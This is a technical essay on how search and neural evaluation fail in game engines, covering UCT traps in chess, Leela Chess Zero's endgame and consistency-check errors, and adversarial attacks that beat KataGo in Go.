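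Averaging can hide a trap. Suppose White can choose between a safe move worth +0.05 and a move that falls into a trap. Black has ten replies to the second move, of which nine leave White with +0.2 and one is checkmate. Minimax gives the second move its true value of −1, but an even average of the replies gives (9 × 0.2 − 1)/10 = +0.08, which is higher than the value of the safe move.

The average is even more misleading at level 3, where Black's winning reply does not give mate immediately. White has ten answers to it, and after each of them Black has ten moves, of which nine leave White with +0.2 and one is mate. The winning reply therefore averages +0.08 for White, and the trap move averages (9 × 0.2 + 0.08)/10 = +0.188. The trap move's average keeps rising as the trap gets deeper, reaching +0.199 at level 5.

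UCT gives more weight to replies that have scored well for Black, because it returns to them more often. But it can't favor the winning reply until that reply looks better than the others. At level 5, it looks only 0.012 better than the other nine. If each playout returns +1 or −1, it takes about 7,000 playouts through that reply for the typical random error in its average score to fall to 0.012.

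Ramanujan and colleagues found the same pattern in real chess positions. They gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needed to find each trap. Each row of the table is one position, and the correct score for the trap move is always −1.

| Trap level | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | 0.167 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | 0.032 |
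| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | 0.010 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | 0.007 |

More search helped mainly with shallow traps. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT directly from the lost position, so that every iteration passed through it, and allowed ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. With level-3 traps, the score quickly fell to −1. With level-5 and level-7 traps, it generally stayed above −0.15, although some level-7 runs did find the win. UCT searched too deep, spending nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven half-moves away when there was a level-7 trap on the board.

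Such traps are common in chess. In 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions after 47 half-moves contained a trap of level 5 or less. Sudden losses of this kind are very unlikely in Go because the player with more territory wins.

Leela is better equipped to handle search traps than the UCT program of 2010. It has policy and value heads, and it passes exact results such as checkmate up the tree. AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish also suggest that good evaluations can largely make up for the traps. But to prove that a position is lost, Leela must reach an exact result after every move the losing side could make, including those with tiny priors.

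### When more search makes the decision worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether more search could make UCT worse. They invented a family of games in which every position is either won or lost. In the harshest version, a player in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win.

A calculation with ten moves per position shows why averages have difficulty identifying the right move. If the first player chooses the right move, all positions after the opponent's reply are still wins for the first player. After a wrong move, 90% of them are wins too, because only one of the opponent's ten replies exploits the mistake. After one more move by each side, the shares are 91.0% and 90.9%. An even average over deeper positions therefore barely distinguishes the right move from a wrong one, even if each position is evaluated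 perfectly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT gets worse with more search in the harshest version of the game, but only if its exploration constant is very large. For a search of 1,000 nodes, their condition requires a constant of about 8,500, at which UCT ignores the scores and spreads its visits almost evenly. We can therefore infer little about practical programs from the proof alone. In their experiments with other games from the family, UCT also got worse with more search under a wide range of conditions.

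They also estimated how often chess resembles these games, using Stockfish 13 searches 20 half-moves deep in place of true values. In 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. This is probably an overestimate, because they counted every score above zero as a win for one side and every score below zero as a win for the other. In a nearly equal position, a tiny drop in score could therefore count as a decisive mistake.

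### Leela against endgame tablebases

Tablebases allow a much larger test that can use Leela itself. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) ran Lc0 version 0.27 on endgames with three and four pieces, including the kings. They tested every legal position in which the player to move could change the result, treating mirror images as one position. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that only delayed a win was counted as correct.

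The tests used two networks from Leela's T60 series. The strong one was the best of the series up to May 2021, and the weak one had received only 60 updates from its random starting weights. The search ran on one thread to make the results repeatable, with smart pruning turned off so that Leela would always follow the PUCT rule, as AlphaZero does.

In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with a 400-node search. The table shows the network's mistakes in the four-piece endings, where each side has a king and one other piece.

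| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 |

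Without search, the strong network was wrong in 0.23% of these positions, or about one in 430. With a 400-node search, it was wrong in one of 29,000. The same search cut the weak network's error rate from 10% to 0.8%, which was still higher than the strong network's rate without search.

Larger searches usually removed more of the errors. In won positions with a pawn on each side, the error rate was 0.44% without search, 0.010% with 400 nodes, 0.0033% with 800 and 0.0015% with 1,600. One exception was won positions with a pawn and a rook, where the rate rose from 0.0033% with 800 nodes to 0.0049% with 1,600, although Haque and colleagues wrote that deeper search helped in all the endings.

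In the queen against rook ending, the search's remaining mistakes all came in positions where checkmate was many moves away, whether in the win or in the loss after a wrong move. Where checkmate was close, a search of 400 nodes corrected everything the policy got wrong.

### A position where search chose a worse move

In one of Haque and colleagues' examples, the raw network found the winning move but the search rejected it. White, to move, has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7.

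White wins by advancing the pawn two squares to d4. Both pawns then run, and each reaches the last rank on its owner's fifth move:

1. d4 g5 2. d5 g4 3. d6 g3 4. d7 g2 5. d8=Q g1=Q

The material is equal, but White moves next and Black's king is in danger. White checks with the queen on d3, and the king can go only to a1 or c1. White then checks on c3. If the king returns to b1, White mates on b2, where the white king protects the queen. From c1, the king can also go to d1, but then White checks from a1. When the king leaves the first rank, White captures the black queen behind it on g1.

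The game is a draw if White instead makes the tempting move of bringing the king closer, to b3, because that uses up a move and lets Black's pawn promote first.

| | Pawn to d4 | King to b3 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +1 | 0 |
| Prior | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| Value head's score | 0.105 | 0.146 |

The policy gave the pawn move only a very slightly higher prior than the king move. With priors this close, the search depended mainly on the values, and the value head rated the king move slightly higher. Leela therefore wrongly played the king move with 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes. At about 2,200 nodes the tree was deep enough to include the win, and the Q of the pawn move rose sharply. Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 nodes on.

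Testing only the raw network and a 3,000-node search would have revealed nothing wrong with this position. The scores were poor even when the move was right, because the value head scored a won position at 0.105.

In another of their positions, White's king is in check from a rook and White has a pawn one square from promotion. Two king moves win and one draws. The policy and the value head both rated the drawing move highest, with the value head scoring it at 0.91. The search took about 12,000 nodes to change its choice. Haque and colleagues concluded that search corrects a bad policy where the value head is accurate, and that a small search can do harm where the value head is inaccurate.

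### Stockfish and Leela in the same endgames

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and Lc0 0.29. It added five-piece endings, in which White had two pieces besides the king and Black had one pawn, and sampled 1% of those positions. The table combines the paper's counts for wins and draws and omits the endings with a lone bishop or knight, where neither side can win.

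| Pieces | Positions | Stockfish's mistakes without search | Leela's mistakes without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45,732 | 0.04% | 0.43% |
| 4 | 9,948,236 | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| 5 | 8,275,235 | 1.63% | 1.69% |

Neither engine was clearly better. Some endings were much harder than average. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, Leela's raw network lost 4.6% of the time and Stockfish's lost 9.6%. When Sadmine and colleagues let the engines search 400 nodes in three of the four-piece endings, both made far fewer mistakes. Leela still made fewer than Stockfish, but the gap was smaller, and comparing the engines at equal node counts favors Leela.

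The comparison has other weaknesses. Sadmine and colleagues limited Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest setting its strength limit offered, which may have caused mistakes that the unrestricted engine would not make. They didn't name the Leela network they used, and it was much less accurate than the strong T60 network in the earlier study. With a rook on each side, it made mistakes in 0.34% of positions, compared with 0.01% for T60. The two studies selected their positions differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

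Both studies tested the accuracy of moves rather than scores. Haque and colleagues proposed future work on the accuracy of the value head and on whether Leela makes consistent decisions in symmetric positions.

### Strong play without perfect play in other solved games

More recently, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) looked for the same gap in games with exact solvers, training AlphaZero-style programs for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner square loses.

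The Connect Four program chose one of the solver's best moves 79% of the time, but it did not do so throughout any of the 60 games. From random positions, it chose a best move 59% of the time. This standard is stricter than the Leela studies' because the solver scores faster wins higher.

In Kong and colleagues' example games of Chomp, the program played perfectly on square boards. On a 9×10 board, it made a mistake on the first move of all 60 games, and it did the same on a 10×11 board.

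Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training targets and left the search unchanged. The program played all 60 games on the 10×11 Chomp board perfectly, but from random positions on that board it was still right only 83% of the time. In Connect Four, its share of best moves rose only to 85%. So in Chomp at least, the network could learn much better play than self-play had taught it. These research programs were far smaller than Leela, and their error rates don't carry over to chess.

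### Meaningless moves in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested Go engines by comparing a position from a real game with an altered version that should have the same value. They altered the position by adding one stone, or one of each color, without changing whose turn it was. They counted an error if an engine judged the original correctly but badly misjudged the altered version.

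Lan and colleagues used KataGo's 40-block network, searching 800 nodes, as the examiner that judged whether two positions were equivalent. Positions counted as equivalent if the same player was to move and the examiner's win chances differed by at most 10 percentage points. Each added stone also had to be meaningless by itself, meaning that playing it changed the win chance by no more than 10 points compared with passing. In Go, most such moves lie inside territory that one player already controls, so the researchers allowed added stones only there.

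The examiner could make the same mistake as the engine under test, especially when both used the same network. Lan and colleagues therefore also had it evaluate the altered position after the best move from the original position, and kept whichever result was higher for the player to move. For example, if the examiner gives Black a 30% chance in the altered position but gives White only 8% after Black plays that move, Black's chance counts as 92%.

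They looked for two kinds of error. In a value error, the engine's estimated win chance was within 15 points of the examiner's in the original position but at least 50 points off in the altered one. In a move error, the engine chose a good move in the original position but, in the altered one, chose a move that lowered its win chance by at least 50 points, even though the original move was still good.

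In one position from an AlphaGo Zero game, Black can capture a large white group by playing at E1. After Lan and colleagues added two irrelevant stones, KataGo, searching 50 nodes, instead played at E11 to save four black stones and gave up the much larger capture.

Adding up to two stones was enough to cause four Go engines, playing without search, to make a value error in 98 to 100% of games and a move error in 92 to 97%. A further test ran KataGo with small searches on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

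| KataGo's nodes | Value error, one stone | Value error, up to two stones | Move error, one stone | Move error, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

These rates are shares of games, and a game counted if even one of its altered positions produced an error. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, so KataGo could handle nearly all of them correctly and still have a rate of 100%. The number of positions tested to find an error is more informative. For value errors, the program tested about 1,000 positions per game against the raw network and about 76,000 against KataGo with 50 nodes. Search made these errors much rarer, though more than half of the games still contained one.

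With a search of five or ten nodes, one added stone caused move errors in more games than with no search. The difference is only two or three games out of 19, but it fits the evidence from chess that a very small search can do harm.

Lan and colleagues asked three amateur players to check 100 examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and accepted the other ten after longer thought and discussion. They recognized all of the raw networks' bad moves as bad when they saw the right move for comparison, but only 70% of the bad moves by engines with search. Only the examiner's judgment supports counting the other 30% as errors.

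Many, but not all, of the move errors came from the network's history input. KataGo relied heavily on the opponent's last move, which in these tests was pointless. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's raw policy over the real order of moves and a rearranged one, the share of games with a move error fell from 84% to 58% for one added stone and from 100% to 89% for up to two.

### Do such positions matter if they never arise?

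In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) objected that these positions are unrealistic. In the move history given to KataGo's network, KataGo has just played a pointless move, which it is unlikely to do. An attacker who can force an opponent to play a particular move also has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

Lan and colleagues admitted that they had no way of steering an engine into their positions during a game, but they argued that an engine that truly understands Go should find a decent move in any legal position, as people do. The importance of this argument depends on what the engine is for. A tournament engine only has to handle positions it can reach, but people who use engines for analysis enter all kinds of positions, including ones from games between beginners.

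Wang and colleagues gave a stronger reply by building an opponent that reaches bad positions through normal legal play. They trained this opponent, the adversary, only in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's moves, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favored the adversary. Lan and colleagues dismissed this because the adversary would have lost under ordinary human scoring. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness.

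### The cyclic-group error

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would notice the danger early enough to save the group. KataGo typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

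| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is far stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits and played badly enough to lose to amateurs. More search by KataGo reduced the adversary's success, but slowly. The difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 50 games.

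The error probably affects nearly every position in the tree, as with a misjudged pawn structure in chess, so the score changes only when the search reaches the capture.

The adversary also beat other Go engines without further training, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

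KataGo had been available since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Years of ordinary games and analysis hadn't exposed the error, which partly supports the objection but also means that good results over those years were weak evidence that the error didn't exist. Wang and colleagues cautioned that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result doesn't establish that chess engines have a blind spot this large.

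### Retraining and new network designs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. After more training against the new networks, the adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it had 100,000.

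In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two more defenses. The first defense was to train KataGo and the adversary alternately against each other for nine rounds. The second was to train a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. The table gives the results of the cyclic attacks, each by an adversary trained for the purpose. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI.

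| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defenses in these rows was enough, though each worked well against attacks it had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of its games to the last one, whose training took about a quarter as much computation as KataGo's own. The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because the adversaries received different amounts of training.

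Search and retraining helped most when combined. Another new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Against the original KataGo, an attack that succeeded at low visit counts had soon succeeded at higher ones too.

Tseng and colleagues also found the "gift" attack, which exploits an unrelated weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search.

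KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might cause the cyclic error because they evaluate a group's safety from local patterns, a method that fails for large groups. The transformer's defeats are evidence against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likelier cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the mistakes they share.

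*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional one. However, nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, and the other defenses had also handled fixed attacks well.

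Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million human games, without self-play. The convolutional network was still vulnerable, so self-play can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. Human players rarely build such rings either, and a network may misjudge them because it has seen so few.

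## Consistency checks on Leela Chess Zero, 2023

Lan and colleagues could identify a Go engine's errors mainly because a longer search gave a different result. There is no comparable check on Leela's evaluation of a chess middlegame. When a grandmaster disagrees with Leela, the grandmaster is usually wrong, and another engine may make the same errors as Leela. Match results show that an engine's moves are good overall, but not which of its evaluations are wrong.

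Fluri and colleagues looked for positions that must have equal true values under the rules of chess, and checked whether Leela's scores for them were equal. Even an amateur can verify that two such positions are equivalent without knowing who is winning.

### What a violation proves

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 37° can still test a calculator's sine function by entering 37° and 143°, which have the same sine. If the outputs differ, the calculator has a bug.

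Fluri and colleagues put the idea in general terms. They start from a relation P between inputs that a person can verify, and a relation Q that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. (These letters have nothing to do with the priors and averages of the search.) A program f is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

P might be the condition that one position is a rotated copy of another, and Q the condition that the two answers are equal. Q can also be an inequality. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

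If the inputs satisfy P but the program's outputs violate Q, at least one output is wrong. The test doesn't show which one, but it sets a minimum for the error. If two scores should be equal but differ by 0.6, at least one is off by 0.3 or more, because no number is closer than 0.3 to both.

There is an obvious objection in chess. A score of +0.4 is never a position's true value, and we don't need a test to tell us that. But a violation also rules out the more generous reading of a score as a forecast. Whatever the right forecast for a position is, an equivalent position has the same one. (If Leela plays worse on a rotated board, a forecast of games between two copies of Leela could depend on the rotation. Such a forecast would be of little use to a player who wants to know who stands better.)

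Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. An engine that scored every position as 0 would pass every check in this study. An engine can also be consistently wrong. The ring of stones that KataGo misjudges is still a ring when the board is rotated, so KataGo would probably misjudge it in every orientation.

Fluri and colleagues mostly chose rules without exceptions, so that every violation would be a real error. As a result, the checks miss many other errors.

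### The four checks

The first consistency check uses forced moves. Suppose White has a king on a1 and a pawn on h2, and Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and a knight on c4. The rook gives check along the a-file and the knight guards b2, so White's only legal move is to move the king to b1. A forced move can't change the result, so if Leela scores the position before the move at −0.90 for White, it should score the position after it at +0.90 for Black.

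The second check rotates and reflects positions that have no pawns or castling rights. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling depends on where the king and rooks started, but the other pieces move the same way in every orientation of the board. A rook on a1 ends up on a8 after a quarter turn clockwise and on h1 after a left-right reflection. Each position has seven such variants: three rotations, a left-right and a top-bottom reflection, and a reflection in each long diagonal. All have the same true value as the original.

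The third check swaps White's and Black's setups and works for any position. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a pawn on e4, Black has a king on g8 and a rook on d8, and White is to move. After the swap, Black has a king on g8 and a pawn on e5, White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1, and Black is to move. The player to move faces the same problem. Fluri and colleagues call this "position mirroring", but unlike a reflection, it also swaps the colors.

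The fourth check compares Leela's evaluations before and after the move it recommends. If Leela scores a position at +0.30 and recommends a knight move, the position after that move should be worth about −0.30 to the opponent.

The first three relations hold exactly for true values. The fourth holds only approximately, partly because the true value stays the same only if the recommended move is a best move. A forecast also has to change as the game goes on, because a score of +0.4 must eventually become 1, 0 or −1. Fluri and colleagues put this change at roughly 1/N per half-move, where N is the number of half-moves left in the game. With 60 half-moves left, that is about 0.017, well below the smallest difference they counted.

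### Engine, network and positions

Fluri and colleagues used version 0.29 of the engine with a network called T807785, which came from a training run that began on April 3, 2022. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, the networks in this run had 15 residual blocks and 512 filters. A residual block consists of two convolutional layers and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. Each filter produces one 8×8 grid of numbers, so every layer outputs 512 grids. Each filter also has a 3×3 set of weights for each of its 512 input grids, so the 30 layers have about 71 million weights in total. The policy head used attention, but the rest of the network was convolutional.

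Fluri and colleagues gave each search 400 nodes, which they considered a good compromise between speed and superhuman strength. They used the repeatable settings described earlier (one thread, one position per batch, no smart pruning).

luk-s, in *rl-testing-experiments*, published the code for the chess tests. The example configuration there differs from the list of settings in the paper in two ways. It leaves out the paper's instruction to turn off "out-of-order evaluation", which lets the engine process remembered positions while it is still filling a batch. This hardly matters when a batch contains only one position. The configuration also turns off Leela's rule of scoring a position as a draw at its second occurrence, which the paper doesn't mention. Anyone who repeats the experiment from the paper alone could therefore get different scores in positions where one side can keep giving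 check.

Three of the checks used 400,000 positions each from Caissabase, a database of master games. Fluri and colleagues wanted middlegames because people have already studied openings and endgames heavily. They chose positions after move 15 with at least ten pieces on the board. At least six of these had to be something other than kings and pawns, or at least seven if there was no queen. The forced-move check also required positions with only one legal move, so its sample differs from those of the other two checks.

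Master games contain few middlegames without pawns, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 pawnless boards for the rotation check. On each board, both sides have a king and the same three other pieces, placed at random, and neither side can castle. The program scored each board in its different orientations and recorded the largest difference between the scores.

The Leela experiments, including further tests with other node counts and a targeted search for bad boards, took the equivalent of 73.5 days on a single graphics processor.

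### The score and the chance of winning

A search produces a Q for every legal move, and Fluri and colleagues used the best move's Q as the position's score. Leela scores each position from the perspective of the player to move, so rotating or reflecting a position, or exchanging the two sides, should leave the score unchanged. The scores before and after a move should be negatives of each other. The size of a violation is how far the two scores are from the expected relation.

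Under this definition, the Q of a move is already an estimate of the position after that move, so the recommended-move check compares two estimates of the same position, one from a search that started before the move and one from a search that started after it. If they differ greatly, at least one is a bad estimate, even if the recommended move was a mistake.

For their example positions, Fluri and colleagues showed the chance of winning instead of Q, because it is easier to understand. Let w, d and l be the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Then Q = w − l and w + d + l = 1. Adding the two equations gives Q + 1 = 2w + d, and so

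w = (Q + 1 − d)/2.

With a Q of 0.4 and a 40% chance of a draw, the chance of winning is (0.4 + 1 − 0.4)/2 = 50%. The same Q can go with very different chances of winning. If Q is 0, the chance of winning is 5% when the chance of a draw is 90%, and 50% when a draw is impossible. Converting a change in the chance of winning into a change in Q therefore requires knowing the chance of a draw.

### Results with 400 nodes

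The table shows how often the difference exceeded each threshold on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | < 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | < 0.01% |
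| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but the samples are so large that even tiny percentages represent many positions. On about 180 of the 200,000 generated boards, the scores differed between orientations by more than 0.5, or a quarter of a point in expected game score. Playing the recommended move changed the score by more than 0.5 in about 120 master positions and by more than 0.25 in about 800. Playing the forced move changed it by more than 0.25 in about 200 positions, and exchanging the sides did so in about 40. The smallest counts are rough because the percentages are rounded, so an entry of 0.01% could mean 20 to 60 positions out of 400,000.

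At a rate of 0.2%, we should expect about one in ten games with 50 middlegame positions to include a recommended move that changes the score by more than 0.25. A website that uses the same settings and looks for blunders by comparing the scores before and after each move could mark a move the engine recommended as a mistake.

Larger violations are still possible despite the zeros in the table. If none of 400,000 randomly chosen positions shows one, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 130,000.

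The rows also measure somewhat different things, because the rotation check compares each board with seven variants and so has more chances to find a large difference. If the seven comparisons were independent and each had a 3.2% chance of exceeding 0.05, then 20.2% of boards would have at least one difference that large. The comparisons are probably not independent, but the row clearly overstates the effect of a single rotation. The boards are also unusual, because random placement often leaves pieces open to capture, and the best move may then decide the game.

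### Four published failures

Fluri and colleagues illustrated each check with a striking failure. Leela's evaluation changed drastically when one board was rotated, and when the two sides were swapped in a position from a master game. In these two examples, its estimate of the winning chance for the player to move changed by up to 69 percentage points. In the third, the estimate changed drastically after the only legal move.

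The fourth example comes from a master game with Black to move. Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, it gave Black no chance, because White could then force mate.

Q must have fallen by at least 0.36. In the first search, Black had a 68% chance of winning and so at most a 32% chance of losing, which means Q was at least 0.36. In the second, Black had no chance of winning, so Q was at most 0. If the second search was almost certain of the mate, Q was close to −1 and the fall was at least about 1.36.

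In most violations nobody can tell which of the two scores is wrong, but here a person can check the mate move by move and confirm that the 68% was wrong. Leela would also have played the losing move in a game with the same settings.

### Why rotating the board changes the score

Fluri and colleagues measured how often the checks fail, but they didn't test the causes. The explanations here and below are inferences from how Leela's network and search work.

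The network's design doesn't make it treat all directions alike. Leela Chess Zero describes layers that calculate each square's new value from the 3×3 squares around it. Each layer uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears, except at the edges. But the weight for the square in front can differ from the weight for the square to the side. Suppose a tiny network adds 0.3 to the score for a rook in front of the king and 0.1 for a rook beside it. A quarter turn that moves the rook from the front to the side lowers the score by 0.2. The value head also contains a layer with separate weights for every square, so a piece's exact location can affect the score.

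The network could still learn the symmetry from its training games, but those games do little to encourage this. Self-play normally starts with 16 pawns on the board, and with pawns the direction does matter. Positions with three pieces and a king on each side and no pawns are probably as rare in self-play as in master games, and the random placement makes them even more unusual. The network therefore evaluates all eight orientations with little relevant experience, and it can make a different error on each.

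The search can then turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose only one unexpected move wins, and the policy gives it a prior of 5% in one orientation and 1% in the other. Under the earlier assumptions about how long the search takes to try unlikely moves, after about 290 visits it makes its fifth visit to the move in the first case but only its first in the second. After 400 nodes, the first search may have found the win while the second has barely explored the move.

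Developers could easily remove these violations without making Leela much better at chess. An engine could score all eight orientations of a pawnless board and report the average, which would give every orientation the same score but take eight times the computation. Averaging would help if the errors were partly random, as AlphaGo Zero's designers assumed when they rotated Go boards during the search, but it would not remove an error that all the orientations share.

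### Why a forced or recommended move changes the score

When a position has only one legal move, a search from that position and a search from the next one should build almost the same tree. In the first search, every visit after the root passes through the forced move, so the second search makes only one more visit to the position after it. The same network evaluates nearly the same positions in nearly the same order.

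The two scores still differ because they average over different parts of the tree. Before the forced move, the score is the move's Q, which averages over all the opponent's replies, including bad ones that the search tried and abandoned. After the move, the score is the Q of the opponent's best reply alone. The first score therefore tends to be too favorable to the player making the forced move.

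The earlier estimate gives a rough size for this averaging error. With the current default settings and a prior of 50% for the best reply, the average after 400 visits can be about 0.045 below the best reply's value, just under the table's smallest threshold of 0.05. A recommended move gets only some of the 400 nodes in the first search, because that search also examines the alternatives. If the move gets 240 visits, the same estimate gives 0.057, just above the threshold. This fits the finding that differences exceeded 0.05 about three times as often for recommended moves as for forced moves, although the two samples contained different positions.

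Many of the small violations may therefore come from averaging in an unfinished search rather than from a misjudged position. If so, the score should usually fall for the player who has just moved, whereas random errors would raise it about as often as they lower it. The paper reports only the size of the differences, but Fluri and colleagues released the individual scores, so anyone could check the direction.

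Averaging can also cause a large difference if the search finds a strong reply late. Suppose White makes a forced move and Black has two serious replies. The first looks equal, and the second is worth +0.90 to Black. At the end of the search, the first reply has 190 visits and the second has 210.

| Score | Calculation | Value for Black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forced move | (190 × 0 + 210 × 0.90)/400 | +0.47 |
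| After the forced move | Q of the most visited reply | +0.90 |

The violation is 0.43, even though both scores come from the same evaluations. The second score is better here because Black would choose the stronger reply.

The first search can also make a worse kind of error with a recommended move, by never examining the opponent's best reply. The rook move to e8 may be an example. The paper doesn't give the priors or visit counts for this position, but suppose, for illustration, that White's strongest reply had a prior of 1% and the rook move got 240 of the 400 visits. Under the earlier assumptions, the search first tries such a reply after about 290 visits to the position, so the first search would miss it. The second search spends all 400 nodes on the position after the rook move and would reach the reply. If the reply gives mate at once, a single visit is enough, because Leela passes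 exact results up the tree. A longer mate would need more visits or a higher prior.

Starting the search one half-move later therefore gives the engine more information about the position the player has chosen, so scores can swing during game analysis even when both players follow the engine's advice.

### Missing move history

The network also takes in the seven previous positions, which a tester may not have. luk-s describes supplying positions to the test program either as complete games or as a text file in a notation called FEN. A FEN records the current board, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights and the move counters, but not the earlier positions, so Leela has to fill those in.

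There is no single correct way to fill the places for the seven earlier boards in the network's input when only the current board is given. lczerolens, a separate library for studying Leela's networks, can repeat the current board in all eight places or leave the seven earlier ones empty. These options give the network different input for the same board, so its output may differ too.

This could affect the forced-move and recommended-move checks. During the first search, the network evaluates the position after the move with the previous position as part of the history. If the tester then enters the new position as a separate FEN, that part of the history is lost, and the second search may start from a different network output for the same board. Sending the original position followed by the move keeps the history intact.

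Missing history is a less likely cause of failures in the rotation check. The generated boards have no real history in any orientation, so Leela fills in the earlier positions the same way each time.

### Why exchanging the sides changes so little

Both checks used the same kind of master positions and the same number of nodes, but the exchange check produced about one fiftieth as many differences above 0.05 as the recommended-move check. The main reason is probably the input format.

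Leela always encodes the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its mirrored copy with the colors swapped differ only in the input plane that marks Black's turn, provided their histories match. In the lczerolens code, that plane makes up 64 of the 7,168 numbers in the input.

Leela therefore passes this check mostly because of its input format. Without that one plane, the two inputs would be identical, and even an untrained network would give them equal outputs. The low failure rate is very weak evidence that Leela's scores for master games are accurate.

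The exchange check helps rule out tiny random differences from the graphics processor as an explanation for the other results. These differences would affect the exchange check too, yet only 0.4% of its pairs differ by more than 0.05, so they can't explain why 19.5% of recommended moves exceed the same threshold. The argument is weaker for the generated boards, where one tactical move often decides the game and a small disturbance may have a larger effect.

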